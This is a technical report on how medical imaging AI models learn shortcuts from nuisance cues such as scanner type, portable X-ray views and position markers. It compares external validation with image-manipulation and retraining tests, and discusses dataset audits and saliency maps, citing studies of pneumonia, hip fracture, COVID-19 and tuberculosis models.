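# Testing medical imaging AI for shortcuts by manipulating suspected nuisance cues, alongside external validation

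## Shortcuts, nuisance cues and the two ways of testing for them

Medical imaging AI takes an X-ray, a scan or a microscope slide and estimates, usually as a probability, whether the patient has a disease. Most systems are neural networks, which learn from large collections of labelled images. A network can score well on such a collection by using features that merely accompany the disease, such as the grain of one scanner's images or a letter that a radiographer placed on the film. A *nuisance cue* is a feature of this kind, which comes from how, where or on what equipment the image was made and is not itself evidence of the disease. A model has learned a *shortcut* when it uses a nuisance cue as a stand-in for the disease because the two occurred together in training.

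Shortcuts can make a model fail in the patients who most need a diagnosis. Doctors insert treatment devices after finding a disease, so a model can learn to detect the device instead of the disease. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) points out that such a model is less accurate in patients who have not yet been treated.

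*External validation* measures how well a finished model performs on patients from institutions that contributed no development data. A *manipulation test* changes one suspected nuisance cue, keeps the clinical content fixed and measures how much the model's output changes.

### How a classifier learns a shortcut

An image classifier is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. In training, a computer runs an image through the function, compares the resulting probability with the label (1 for diseased, 0 for healthy) and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over thousands of images. Developers usually split their data into a training set for adjusting the weights, a validation set for choosing between versions, and a test set held back for the final score. All three sets often come from the same hospitals, so using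 the validation set is not external validation.

During training, any feature that separates the diseased images from the healthy ones reduces the error, whether or not it relates to anatomy. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) showed this with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than chance when the shapes moved. A test on similar data could not have shown that the network was using position, because classifying by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels would all have passed.

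Kooi (2022), in *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis*, gives a medical example with two scanner manufacturers whose images look very different. If all the training images with disease come from one manufacturer and all those without it come from the other, and the manufacturer is much easier to recognise than the disease, a model can classify the training set perfectly without learning any sign of disease. Its accuracy is 50% on a test set where each manufacturer supplies half the images of each class.

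The vocabulary in this field is loose. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists "spurious correlations", "Clever Hans behavior" and "confounders" as other names for shortcut learning. This report uses "spurious correlation" more narrowly, to mean a property of the data alone.

### What the scores mean

Suppose a test set holds 20 patients with pneumonia and 80 without. The model gives each patient a probability of pneumonia, and those above a chosen threshold are flagged. If the model flags 18 of the 20 patients with pneumonia, its *sensitivity* is 90%. If it clears 60 of the 80 others, its *specificity* is 75%. Lowering the threshold catches more pneumonia cases but also produces more false alarms. With only 20 pneumonia patients, one more missed case lowers sensitivity by five percentage points, so figures for small subgroups are rough.

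*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (often written AUC), is the chance that the model scores a random ill patient above a random healthy one. It needs no threshold. If two ill patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. The ill patient scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means the model systematically ranks healthy patients above ill ones.

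*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, of 100 patients who each receive a probability of 0.3, about 30 should have the disease. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged but ruin the calibration. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained three chest X-ray classifiers on top of an existing medical model. The classifiers had AUROCs between 0.839 and 0.905, but all three were miscalibrated to some degree.

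These scores are averages over a particular mix of patients and machines. In another of Kooi's examples, a model has a sensitivity of 100% on manufacturer A's images and 50% on manufacturer B's. If 90% of the test images come from A, the overall sensitivity is 95%. At a hospital with the proportions reversed, it would be 55%. This drop can happen even if the model doesn't use a shortcut.

### From the patient to the model

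Nuisance cues can enter at every step between the patient and the network. For someone with a fever and a cough who needs a chest X-ray, the first step is the choice of machine. A patient who can walk usually stands in the radiology department while the beam passes from back to front, giving a posteroanterior (PA) view. Someone too ill to move usually gets an anteroposterior (AP) view, with the beam passing from front to back, often from a portable machine at the bedside. The heart lies farther from the detector in an AP view, so its outline looks larger (Yayan 2026, *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*). The X-ray source may also be closer. At the hospital in *Serum LDH*, a study of children with COVID-19, the distance was 100 cm for AP films and 180 cm for PA films. A large heart outline can therefore indicate which machine was used and, in turn, how ill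 the patient was.

Patient positioning can also act as a nuisance cue. *AI-based radiodiagnosis using chest X-rays*, a review, notes that the heart appears enlarged in a PA view when the patient is turned slightly to the left. Radiographers also place an "R" or "L" marker on the image to show the side of the body, and its style and position can differ between departments. Among acquisition settings, a low radiation dose leaves more grain, which can serve as a cue even when nobody can see it.

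Software then turns the detector's readings into a picture. In CT, which builds cross-sections from many X-ray projections, a filter called a reconstruction kernel largely determines how sharp the image is. Kooi notes that vendors use different kernels, and that radiologists choose a kernel to suit the abnormality they want to see. An image's sharpness can therefore reflect what the radiologist suspected. *Zero-Shot Vertebral Instance Segmentation on DICOM Spine Radiographs Using Promptable Segment Anything* points out that, for ordinary radiographs, manufacturers' software enhances contrast and edges, and the pixel values have no standard physical unit.

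Export can add further differences. A medical image file may include a look-up table that translates stored numbers into brightness, and a converter that ignores the table produces a picture with different brightness. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, found that applying these tables reduced the differences in pixel intensity between manufacturers. Export can also burn text into the picture.

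Cropping may then leave a border that reveals which dataset an image came from. *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* (2020) cites a network that identified the source dataset with over 90% accuracy from the border region alone, which showed no pathology. Normalisation, the last step, rescales brightness to a common range. If it maps each image's darkest and brightest pixels to the ends of that range, a bright metal marker in the corner can set the maximum and darken the rest of the image, including the lungs.

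Some of these cues are *site cues*, which come from a hospital's equipment and processing, such as a manufacturer's sharpening or a converter's border. A model can use a site cue to predict disease when the hospitals in its training data have different disease rates. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) gives this as the likely reason for one pneumonia model's inflated score. Others are *workflow cues*, which come from a hospital's routines, such as using the portable machine for the sickest patients. A workflow cue can arise within a single hospital, and it will also appear at any other hospital with the same routine.

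In *Source Matters*, Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024) instead divide these cues by form into external objects, like tags and devices, and properties of the imaging itself, such as noise and intensity. The difference matters when changing a cue, because an editor can paint over a tag but not over the texture of an entire scan.

### Correlation, encoding, reliance and fragility

The portable machine can illustrate four things that are easy to confuse, and some notation helps distinguish them. Let U be the clinical content of an image and Z the cue, with Z = 1 if the film looks like it came from a portable machine and Z = 0 otherwise. Let f(U, Z) be the model's predicted probability.

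A *spurious correlation* is an association in the data between Z and the disease label, whether or not any model uses it. Yayan measured a correlation similar to the portable-machine one in 112,104 chest X-rays from a public American dataset, which does not mark portable machines separately. The odds that an image carried the label "consolidation" (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) were 3.27 times as high for AP as for PA views, after adjustment for age and sex. The portable-machine correlation is real and would even help prediction in that hospital, but it is spurious because the machine is not a sign of disease. A rule based on it would fail if the hospital began to use portable machines for everyone.

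*Cue encoding* means that the cue can be read from the model's internal representation, the list of numbers the network computes before giving an answer. Researchers usually check for this by training a small second classifier, called a probe, to predict the machine from those numbers. A probe will often succeed because films from different machines look different, but its success does not show that the disease prediction depends on the machine.

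Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, give strong evidence that models can encode a cue to a similar degree but differ in how much it affects their performance. The cue they studied was the patient's age rather than the machine. They compared chest X-ray models whose representations revealed age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in models trained on data with ages balanced between ill and healthy patients, and by 47% in models trained on data where the ill were much older. A probe's failure to detect a cue doesn't prove that a model is safe either, since information can affect the output before a simple probe can easily read it, as *Inference Dynamics* (2026) notes.

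*Cue reliance* means that the output changes when the cue changes and the clinical content stays the same, so f(U, 1) differs from f(U, 0). A manipulation test tries to measure this difference. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026), a review of large pretrained models, makes the same distinction between encoding and reliance and calls for tests that alter nuisance factors while preserving clinical content.

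A model's reliance on a cue is a shortcut only if the cue is a nuisance, and deciding whether it is takes medical judgement. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) removed age and sex information from retinal imaging models, and the AUROC for glaucoma fell by up to 0.09 on one dataset. The models might have been treating old eyes as diseased, but the removal might also have destroyed genuine signs of glaucoma, because glaucoma and ageing both change the optic disc. When Sharma repeated the comparison with ill and healthy patients of similar age, the drop was no longer detectable, which points to a shortcut.

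*Fragility* is failure on images unlike those in the training data. A model trained only on PA films from a radiology department cannot have learned to associate portable films with illness, but it may still misread them because they are grainier and the heart looks larger.

Shortcuts and fragility can both lower performance on portable films, but a shortcut should also shift scores in a predictable direction, whereas fragility need not. If the portable look was associated with disease in the training data, adding it should raise the predicted probability of disease for ill and healthy patients alike, and removing it should lower that probability. For example, adding it might raise a healthy patient's score from 0.20 to 0.45 and an ill patient's from 0.70 to 0.85.

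Results from two commercial tools show why the direction of a change in performance matters. In *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, specificity for airspace disease fell from 94.8% on PA films to 82.1% on portable AP films for one tool, and from 94.4% to 86.1% for the other. A tool that treated portable films as a sign of illness would produce more false alarms on them, as these tools did. For fluid around the lungs, however, one tool's sensitivity fell from 72.3% to 44.7%. The same shortcut should have made it flag more portable films, so harder images or fragility seem likelier explanations there. Neither comparison can establish the cause, because the portable and PA films show different patients.

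Experimenters can show the direction of a cue's effect by moving the cue to the opposite class. Juodelyte and colleagues trained models on CT images with an artificial tag on the diseased cases, then tested them with the tag on the healthy ones. The AUROC of one set of models fell to 0.02, whereas a model that could no longer tell the classes apart would have scored near 0.5. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies the same logic to robots. It swaps visual cues between tasks and counts how often the robot attempts the task previously paired with the cue, separately from how often it succeeds.

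The direction of a score change alone does not establish that a model uses a shortcut. A clumsy edit that leaves a grey smear over the lung might look like pneumonia and raise every score, even if the model uses no shortcut.

### Changing the images or retraining the model

External validation leaves both the model and the images unchanged. It remains uncommon, and Phuntsho and colleagues could confirm it in only 173 (24.5%) of the 705 studies they reviewed. They also warn that an outside hospital may share scanners, preprocessing or referral routines with the hospitals that supplied the training data, so a shortcut may still work there.

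Manipulation tests come in two forms. A *fixed-model test* changes the inputs of a finished model. An investigator might erase the "R" marker from 1,000 X-rays and compare the model's outputs before and after. The result applies to the same model that a hospital would use. However, an edited image may resemble nothing in the training data, so the output may change because the image is unusual, even if the model doesn't rely on the marker.

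Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much accuracy a network can lose because altered images are unfamiliar to it. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in everyday photographs with a constant value. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task had therefore survived, and most of the drop came from unfamiliar input. Edits to medical images are usually far smaller, but a drop in accuracy after such an edit may also come from unfamiliar input.

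A *retraining test* trains new models on altered data, for instance with every marker erased, or with portable films equally common among ill and healthy patients. It shows what a model can learn from the data. Brown and colleagues used this approach when they trained 125 versions of a model for each dataset, varying how strongly each one encoded age. Altered images are much less unfamiliar to the new models, which were trained on them, but the test doesn't examine the original model. Even if the new models remain accurate without the markers, the original may still have used them, since another feature can carry the same information. Retraining also requires the training data, which hospitals that buy finished software rarely have, so they are usually limited to fixed-model tests.

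## What external validation catches and what it misses

Tests at new hospitals have exposed failures that tests on data like the training data had missed. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) reported what they believed to be the first such test of neural networks in radiology, and later studies have repeatedly found similar drops in performance. However, a model can score just as well at a new hospital because its shortcut works there too, and its score can fall for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

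### Pneumonia and hip fracture

Zech and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient-care network in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 1.2% at the NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana. A network trained on NIH images had an AUROC of 0.750 on new NIH patients and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. One trained on Mount Sinai images had an AUROC of 0.802 on new Mount Sinai patients and 0.717 at the NIH. Both also scored slightly lower in Indiana than on new patients from the hospital where they were trained, but Indiana supplied only 39 images with pneumonia, too few to tell a drop of that size from chance.

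A third network, trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together, had an AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals but only 0.815 in Indiana. The 0.931 was misleadingly high, because the same network scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone.

The combined score was higher because AUROC compares every ill patient with every healthy one, including patients from different hospitals. Given the two pneumonia rates, about 73% of the pairs in the combined test set matched an ill patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from the NIH. A model can rank all of those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. When Zech and colleagues ignored the images and scored every patient by their hospital's average pneumonia rate, the AUROC was 0.861.

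A network trained to identify the hospital an image came from was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal position markers helped, but the network could identify the hospital without them. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Erasing the markers would therefore have left most of the site cue in place.

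To test whether pneumonia models exploit this cue, Zech and colleagues built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. They varied the pneumonia rate at each hospital but kept the overall rate at 5%. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the network's AUROC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on new patients from the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. With the rates reversed, the AUROCs were 0.849 and 0.683, respectively.

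This retraining test is stronger evidence of a shortcut than an ordinary drop in performance on external data, because the datasets differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. The size of the loss in Indiana is less certain because it is based on 39 cases.

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar problem within a single health system. A model trained on 17,587 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai detected fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. The images also revealed all 19 other variables the researchers tried to predict, including the scanner model (AUROC 1.00) and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). Hospital process variables such as these predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89 without any image.

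The team then built smaller test sets that paired each of the 207 fracture images with an image without a fracture. They first chose the non-fracture images at random, then matched them to the fracture cases on more and more variables.

| Variables matched between fracture and non-fracture images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent fall | 0.67 |
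| All of these plus hospital process variables, such as scanner and department | 0.52 |

The fractures were the same in every test set, so a model that recognised fractures should still have beaten chance in the last one. This model did not, which suggests that nearly all of its performance came from the matched variables. But the model was fairly weak. It was trained on only 572 fracture images, and Badgeley and colleagues shrank every image to 299 by 299 pixels and summarised it in ten numbers.

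A hip fracture model that Gale and others developed in Adelaide passed the same check, with an AUROC of 0.99 before and after matching. Its training set had twice as many images, cropped to the hip joint and kept at a much higher resolution. The check was less thorough for this model because the Adelaide records contained fewer variables to match.

Like a manipulation test, matching breaks the link between a cue and the disease, but it does so by changing which patients are included rather than by editing their images. It depends on good records and can't balance unrecorded cues.

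### COVID-19 and more recent results

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took images of infected patients from one source and images of uninfected patients from another, which created nearly ideal conditions for shortcuts. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint 2020; *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021). Their first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 images from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 negative images from the NIH, so any consistent difference between the two sources perfectly predicted the label.

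The second dataset was assembled more carefully. Its positive and negative images all came from the Valencia region of Spain, but the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two groups dated from different periods. Models trained on the first dataset lost half of their predictive performance on the second. Models trained on the second dataset also did well on new images from it but poorly on the first, so taking both groups from one region had not solved the problem.

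According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advise that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative images. The pneumonia experiments suggest that this is necessary but may not be enough. Both hospitals in those experiments supplied images of ill and healthy patients, but the networks still used the difference in disease rates between the hospitals.

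Newer networks have the same weakness. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven network designs on each of four large public collections of chest X-rays and tested them on the other three. The collections were CheXpert (Stanford), MIMIC-CXR (Boston), ChestX-ray14 (NIH) and PadChest (Spain). The comparison covered five diseases and a "no finding" label, and used only PA films, so differences between AP and PA views could not have caused the drops in performance. The table gives the average AUROC for DenseNet161, which did best of the seven designs in three of the four cases when tested on the same collection it was trained on.

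| Trained on | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.848 | 0.561 | 0.550 | 0.766 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.501 | 0.879 | 0.478 | 0.490 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.516 | 0.652 | 0.921 | 0.723 |
| PadChest | 0.646 | 0.578 | 0.814 | 0.944 |

Networks that performed about equally well on the dataset they were trained on could differ widely on external data. DenseNet161 scored 0.879 and ResNet101 scored 0.872 on MIMIC-CXR, where both had trained, but they scored 0.490 and 0.860 on PadChest, a Spanish dataset. Harder cases or poor labels can't explain the gap between them on PadChest, because both were tested on the same patients and labels. However, Rafferty and Rajan used a single random seed for all their training runs, so the gap may be due as much to chance in training as to design.

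In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026) trained a tuberculosis screening network five times on TBX11K, a public collection of chest X-rays, and averaged the predictions. The AUROC was 0.999 on separate TBX11K images and 0.629 on each of two outside collections, Shenzhen and Montgomery.

External validation also shows whether a decision threshold still works. Akhtar and colleagues tested four vision-language models, which score an image by how well it matches a written description and need no training on local labels. They set each model's threshold to catch 95% of the tuberculosis cases in the TBX11K training images, then applied it unchanged to four other image sets. Sensitivity stayed at 95% or above in only four of the 16 combinations of model and image set. In two of those four, the model flagged almost everyone, with a specificity below 5%. One of Rafferty and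 Rajan's networks, trained on ChestX-ray14, had a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of 0.1% on MIMIC-CXR. A hospital would soon notice such a failure, even without knowing its cause.

### How a shortcut survives at a new hospital

Suppose 80% of diseased patients and 20% of healthy patients at hospital A have a certain cue in their images, such as the look of a portable machine, and a model trained there uses only this cue. If we pick one diseased and one healthy patient at random, there is a 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% chance that only the diseased patient has the cue, in which case the model ranks the pair correctly. In another 32% of pairs, both patients or neither have the cue. These ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

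Hospital B uses its portable machines in the same way, so the AUROC there is also 0.80 and external validation shows no drop. At hospital C, every patient has a portable X-ray, so all the pairs are ties, the AUROC is 0.5, and a threshold that flags the cue flags everyone. The model detects the cue and not the disease at all three hospitals, but developers who test it only at B will not discover this.

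Real models usually combine shortcuts with genuine signs of disease, so both can contribute to an external validation score. A shortcut raises that score if the model can still recognise the cue in the new images and the cue is still associated with the disease there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained on one dataset to recognise a patient's sex, or to tell AP from PA views, also worked well on the other. A COVID-19 model could therefore use either feature in both datasets, and doing so would improve its score wherever the feature had the same association with COVID-19.

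The difference in patient positioning between positive and negative images was consistent across the two datasets, and edits to the images, including swapped position markers, indicated that the models relied on positioning. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19, reasoning that half of the performance had disappeared on outside data and that shortcuts explained part of the rest. This assumes that the lost half came entirely from shortcuts, and they did not measure how much of the remainder did.

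Networks' ability to recognize race also carries over between hospitals. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White, which radiologists generally consider impossible from an X-ray. The AUROC was between 0.97 and 0.99 on chest X-rays from the same datasets as the training images, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on X-rays from other datasets. Obvious stand-ins for race predicted it far less well, with an AUROC of 0.55 for body mass index and at most 0.61 for the diseases recorded.

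Sex and race are traits of the patient, not the equipment, so they aren't strictly nuisance cues, but a model can use them as stand-ins for disease in the same way. Gichoya and colleagues did not show that a model trained to detect disease relies on race. If one did, and the disease was more common in the same racial group at both the training hospital and the external one, part of the model's external validation score would come from recognising race.

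External validation probably has the most trouble catching shortcuts based on routine care, because hospitals everywhere treat patients in similar ways. For example, a chest tube is a common treatment for a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung with air around it). A model that detects the tubes will do well at any hospital where many of the images show patients after treatment, even if it misses untreated patients. Zech and colleagues warned that models using such cues "may even generalize well but ultimately have limited clinical utility".

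Hospitals may also share equipment and software. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards used portable machines from Konica Minolta, while the emergency department used Fujifilm machines, whose images were stored with black and white reversed. A network correctly identified the department for all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% of portable images, against 32.8% in the emergency department), so the difference in the images' appearance could help predict the disease. Another hospital that divided the same two brands between the same departments could reproduce the cue. Zech and colleagues noticed the difference only when they looked through the images by hand afterwards.

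Public datasets can make a test less independent than it seems. A COVID-19 test set built from the same online collection of positive images and the same NIH negatives as the training set would contain the same differences between sources, even if no image appeared in both. Overlap is harder to rule out with foundation models because few outsiders can check all their training data. CheXficient, one of the models that Akhtar and colleagues tested, had an AUROC of 0.878 on a Vietnamese collection called VinDr-CXR, but this result is not external validation because the model's developers list that collection among its training sources.

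Collections that seem separate may also share images. Akhtar and colleagues found no exact copies across their tuberculosis collections, but they found 249 pairs of very similar images, which nobody has confirmed as duplicates. After they removed all 313 images involved and retrained the network, the AUROC on the remaining Shenzhen images rose from 0.633 to 0.733, so there was no sign that overlap had inflated the external validation score. However, two of the five training runs got worse.

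Finally, a pooled score can hide a failure in one group of patients. If 90% of the patients in an external test set come from hospital B and 10% from hospital C, with equal numbers of ill and healthy patients from each, the cue-only model's AUROC is 0.77. This is only slightly below 0.80, even though the model is useless at C.

The overall VinDr-CXR result hides a similar failure. CheXficient's AUROC for tuberculosis was 0.945 when the comparison patients had no abnormal finding, 0.466 when they had pneumonia and 0.372 when they had a lung tumour. Patients with no finding made up 2,051 of the 2,836 without tuberculosis, so they largely determined the overall AUROC of 0.878. The model separated tuberculosis from normal lungs well, but it tended to give patients with pneumonia or a lung tumour higher tuberculosis scores than patients who had tuberculosis.

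### Other explanations for a drop

A new hospital differs from the old one in many ways at once, including its disease spectrum, the range of conditions and severities among its patients. Using only images from TBX11K, Akhtar and colleagues isolated the effect of disease spectrum by comparing the same 200 tuberculosis images first with those of 800 healthy patients and then with those of 800 patients who had other illnesses. Every vision-language model's AUROC was lower in the second comparison, by between 0.075 and 0.306. The same model could therefore get very different results at a hospital that screens healthy people and at one that investigates sick people, whether or not the model uses a shortcut.

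Differences in the comparison patients can't easily explain why the score of the network trained on TBX11K fell from 0.999 to 0.629 on external data. Half of the comparison patients in TBX11K had other illnesses, whereas those in Shenzhen and Montgomery all had normal X-rays, which should have made the task easier. Differences in the severity of the tuberculosis cases could still have contributed.

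Severity also complicates the pneumonia results. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable X-rays of inpatients, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Mild pneumonia is harder to see than advanced pneumonia, so even a model that uses no shortcut could score differently on the two groups.

Hospitals may also define the disease differently. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted pneumonia as present when the radiologist's report mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than at the NIH or in Indiana. Many labels are also doubtful. Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to review 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, and each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels in both sets. For pneumonia, agreement ranged from 15% to 45%. If two collections contain different labelling errors, a model trained on the first can lose accuracy on the second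 just because it learned the first collection's errors.

These differences can also raise a score. ResNet101, trained on CheXpert, had an AUROC of 0.816 on CheXpert and 0.880 on PadChest. Zech and colleagues point out that a model trained on noisy labels may do better on an external test set for which a doctor has selected clear examples. An easier test set can offset the loss from a failed shortcut, so a steady score doesn't rule out that the model relies on a shortcut.

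DeGrave and colleagues tested some of the rival explanations for their COVID-19 results. Many of the positive images in their first dataset came from publications, which tend to show obvious disease, whereas the Spanish images were labeled using laboratory tests, so some positive patients' X-rays might look normal. They therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but performance still dropped on outside data. They also tried simpler models, which some researchers had expected to be less prone to shortcuts, and these did no better.

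They concluded that spurious correlations were the best explanation. Neither check rules out fragility, though, because a network trained on pictures cropped from publications might misread ordinary hospital images even if it had never used an image's source as a cue. Since fragility alone could have produced the same scores on external data, their analysis of which parts of the image the models used is better evidence for a shortcut.

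## How suspected cues are found by inspecting data and models

A manipulation test covers only the cues that researchers think to change. Zech and colleagues happened to notice, while looking through images by hand, that some Mount Sinai X-rays had black and white reversed. Researchers can also identify suspected cues from the records that accompany the images, the staff who take them, maps of the pixels that influence a model, and the model's internal representation.

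### Records and staff

The cheapest check is to count how often the disease occurs for each device, ward, view and date. Pedersen and colleagues give such counts for PadChest, whose images come from two manufacturers' machines. These are their training images:

| Manufacturer | Images | Pneumothorax | Enlarged heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging Dynamics | 34,683 | 29 (0.08%) | 3,034 (8.7%) |
| Philips | 34,439 | 219 (0.64%) | 3,190 (9.3%) |

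Pneumothorax is almost eight times as common in the Philips images, so recognising the manufacturer could help a model detect it. The same cue would barely help a model detect an enlarged heart, so developers have to repeat the count for every disease.

An association in the records matters only if the attribute can be detected in the images. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method that measures each recorded attribute's *utility* (how much information it gives about the label) and *detectability* (how well a network can recover it from the image). In a collection of 25,331 skin images labelled malignant or benign, the year of collection had the highest utility, at 0.052, and a detectability of 0.862. The original height and width of the image came close behind. The patient's age had a utility of 0.035 but was hard to detect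 (0.112), and skin colour had a utility of zero.

Image size can indicate which camera or clinic an image came from. Drenkow and colleagues had cropped and resized every image to the same dimensions before the audit, so the network must have recovered the original size from some other trace.

*Data AUDIT* (2023), which describes an earlier version of the method, points out that detectability is hard to judge when an attribute is closely tied to the label. If nearly all the malignant lesions came from one camera, a network that recognised malignancy would also seem to recognise the camera. The method therefore accounts for the label when measuring detectability.

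Such audits can only use recorded information, which can be wrong. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five NIH X-rays labelled as having no chest drain and found a drain in three of them. The labels came from a network that was trained only on X-rays of patients with pneumothorax and then applied to patients without it. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a count based on these labels could mislead.

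Interviews with staff can supply information that the files leave out. A radiographer knows which patients get the portable machine, who places the markers and when the department changed its software. There seems to be no published study of how many cues such interviews uncover, so the case for them rests mostly on common sense.

The closest evidence comes from experts who checked cues that software had already suggested. Drenkow and colleagues report that domain experts confirmed the risks their audits flagged. In *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023), three radiologists marked confounders in real chest X-rays to check whether the original data contained cues, such as catheters, that a model's generated explanations can show. However, interviews and reviews are unlikely to reveal cues that experts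 can't see, such as a scanner's noise pattern.

### Saliency maps

A *saliency map* colours the pixels that most affect a model's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, highlights the cells in a coarse grid of features deep inside the network that contribute most to the score for a disease. LIME hides patches of the image in many combinations and estimates each patch's effect on the output.

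*Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) showed with maps that a skin model was using the dark corners of the images. It also warned that inspecting maps one at a time would probably become impractical for large test sets.

Dark corners are easy to spot because they are always in the same place, but other cues are spread across the image. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) mapped the pixels that a network used to tell AP from PA X-rays. The network relied on the markers and on pixels throughout the image, including the lungs. A pneumonia model that relied on the view could therefore produce a map that looked medically sensible.

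Even a sharply focused map shows which region of an image a model relies on, but not which property of that region. If a map for pneumothorax highlights the edge of the lung, the model may be responding to the escaped air, a chest drain or the grain of the image. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a property such as overall brightness is difficult to assign to particular pixels.

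In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a controlled study of whether explanations reveal unknown cues. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class. They judged the explanations against a manipulation test of which models relied on the cue. In this test, they added the cue to images that a model had assigned to other classes and measured the share that moved to the cue's class. They counted models above 85% as relying on the cue and models below 10% as not relying on it.

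Maps usually highlighted the tag when the researchers knew about it and chose images that contained it, but they also highlighted the tag for models that did not use it. On the hand X-rays, the similarity (1 means identical) between the actual map and an ideal one marking only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81 for models that used the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for models that did not. No type of map reliably revealed the blur.

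Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier. People who had not been warned about possible cues gave a model that relied on one a median rating of 4 when they saw only its predictions. The median fell to 3 when they also saw any of three kinds of explanation, which was still not low enough to reject the model, and one kind lowered the rating of a sound model just as much. Among people who had been warned, only those who saw how strongly the output depended on named concepts, such as stripes, rejected the faulty model. Radiologists might do better with images they know well.

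*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may detect unknown cues. It proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation do this.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (November 2026), Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria tested a narrower use of saliency maps, as a warning that a particular prediction is wrong. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on NIH X-rays, then tested both on 25,554 images from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi, which gave 303,768 decisions per network. For 520 findings that radiologists had outlined at Stanford, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative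 point, hit the outline 88.8% of the time.

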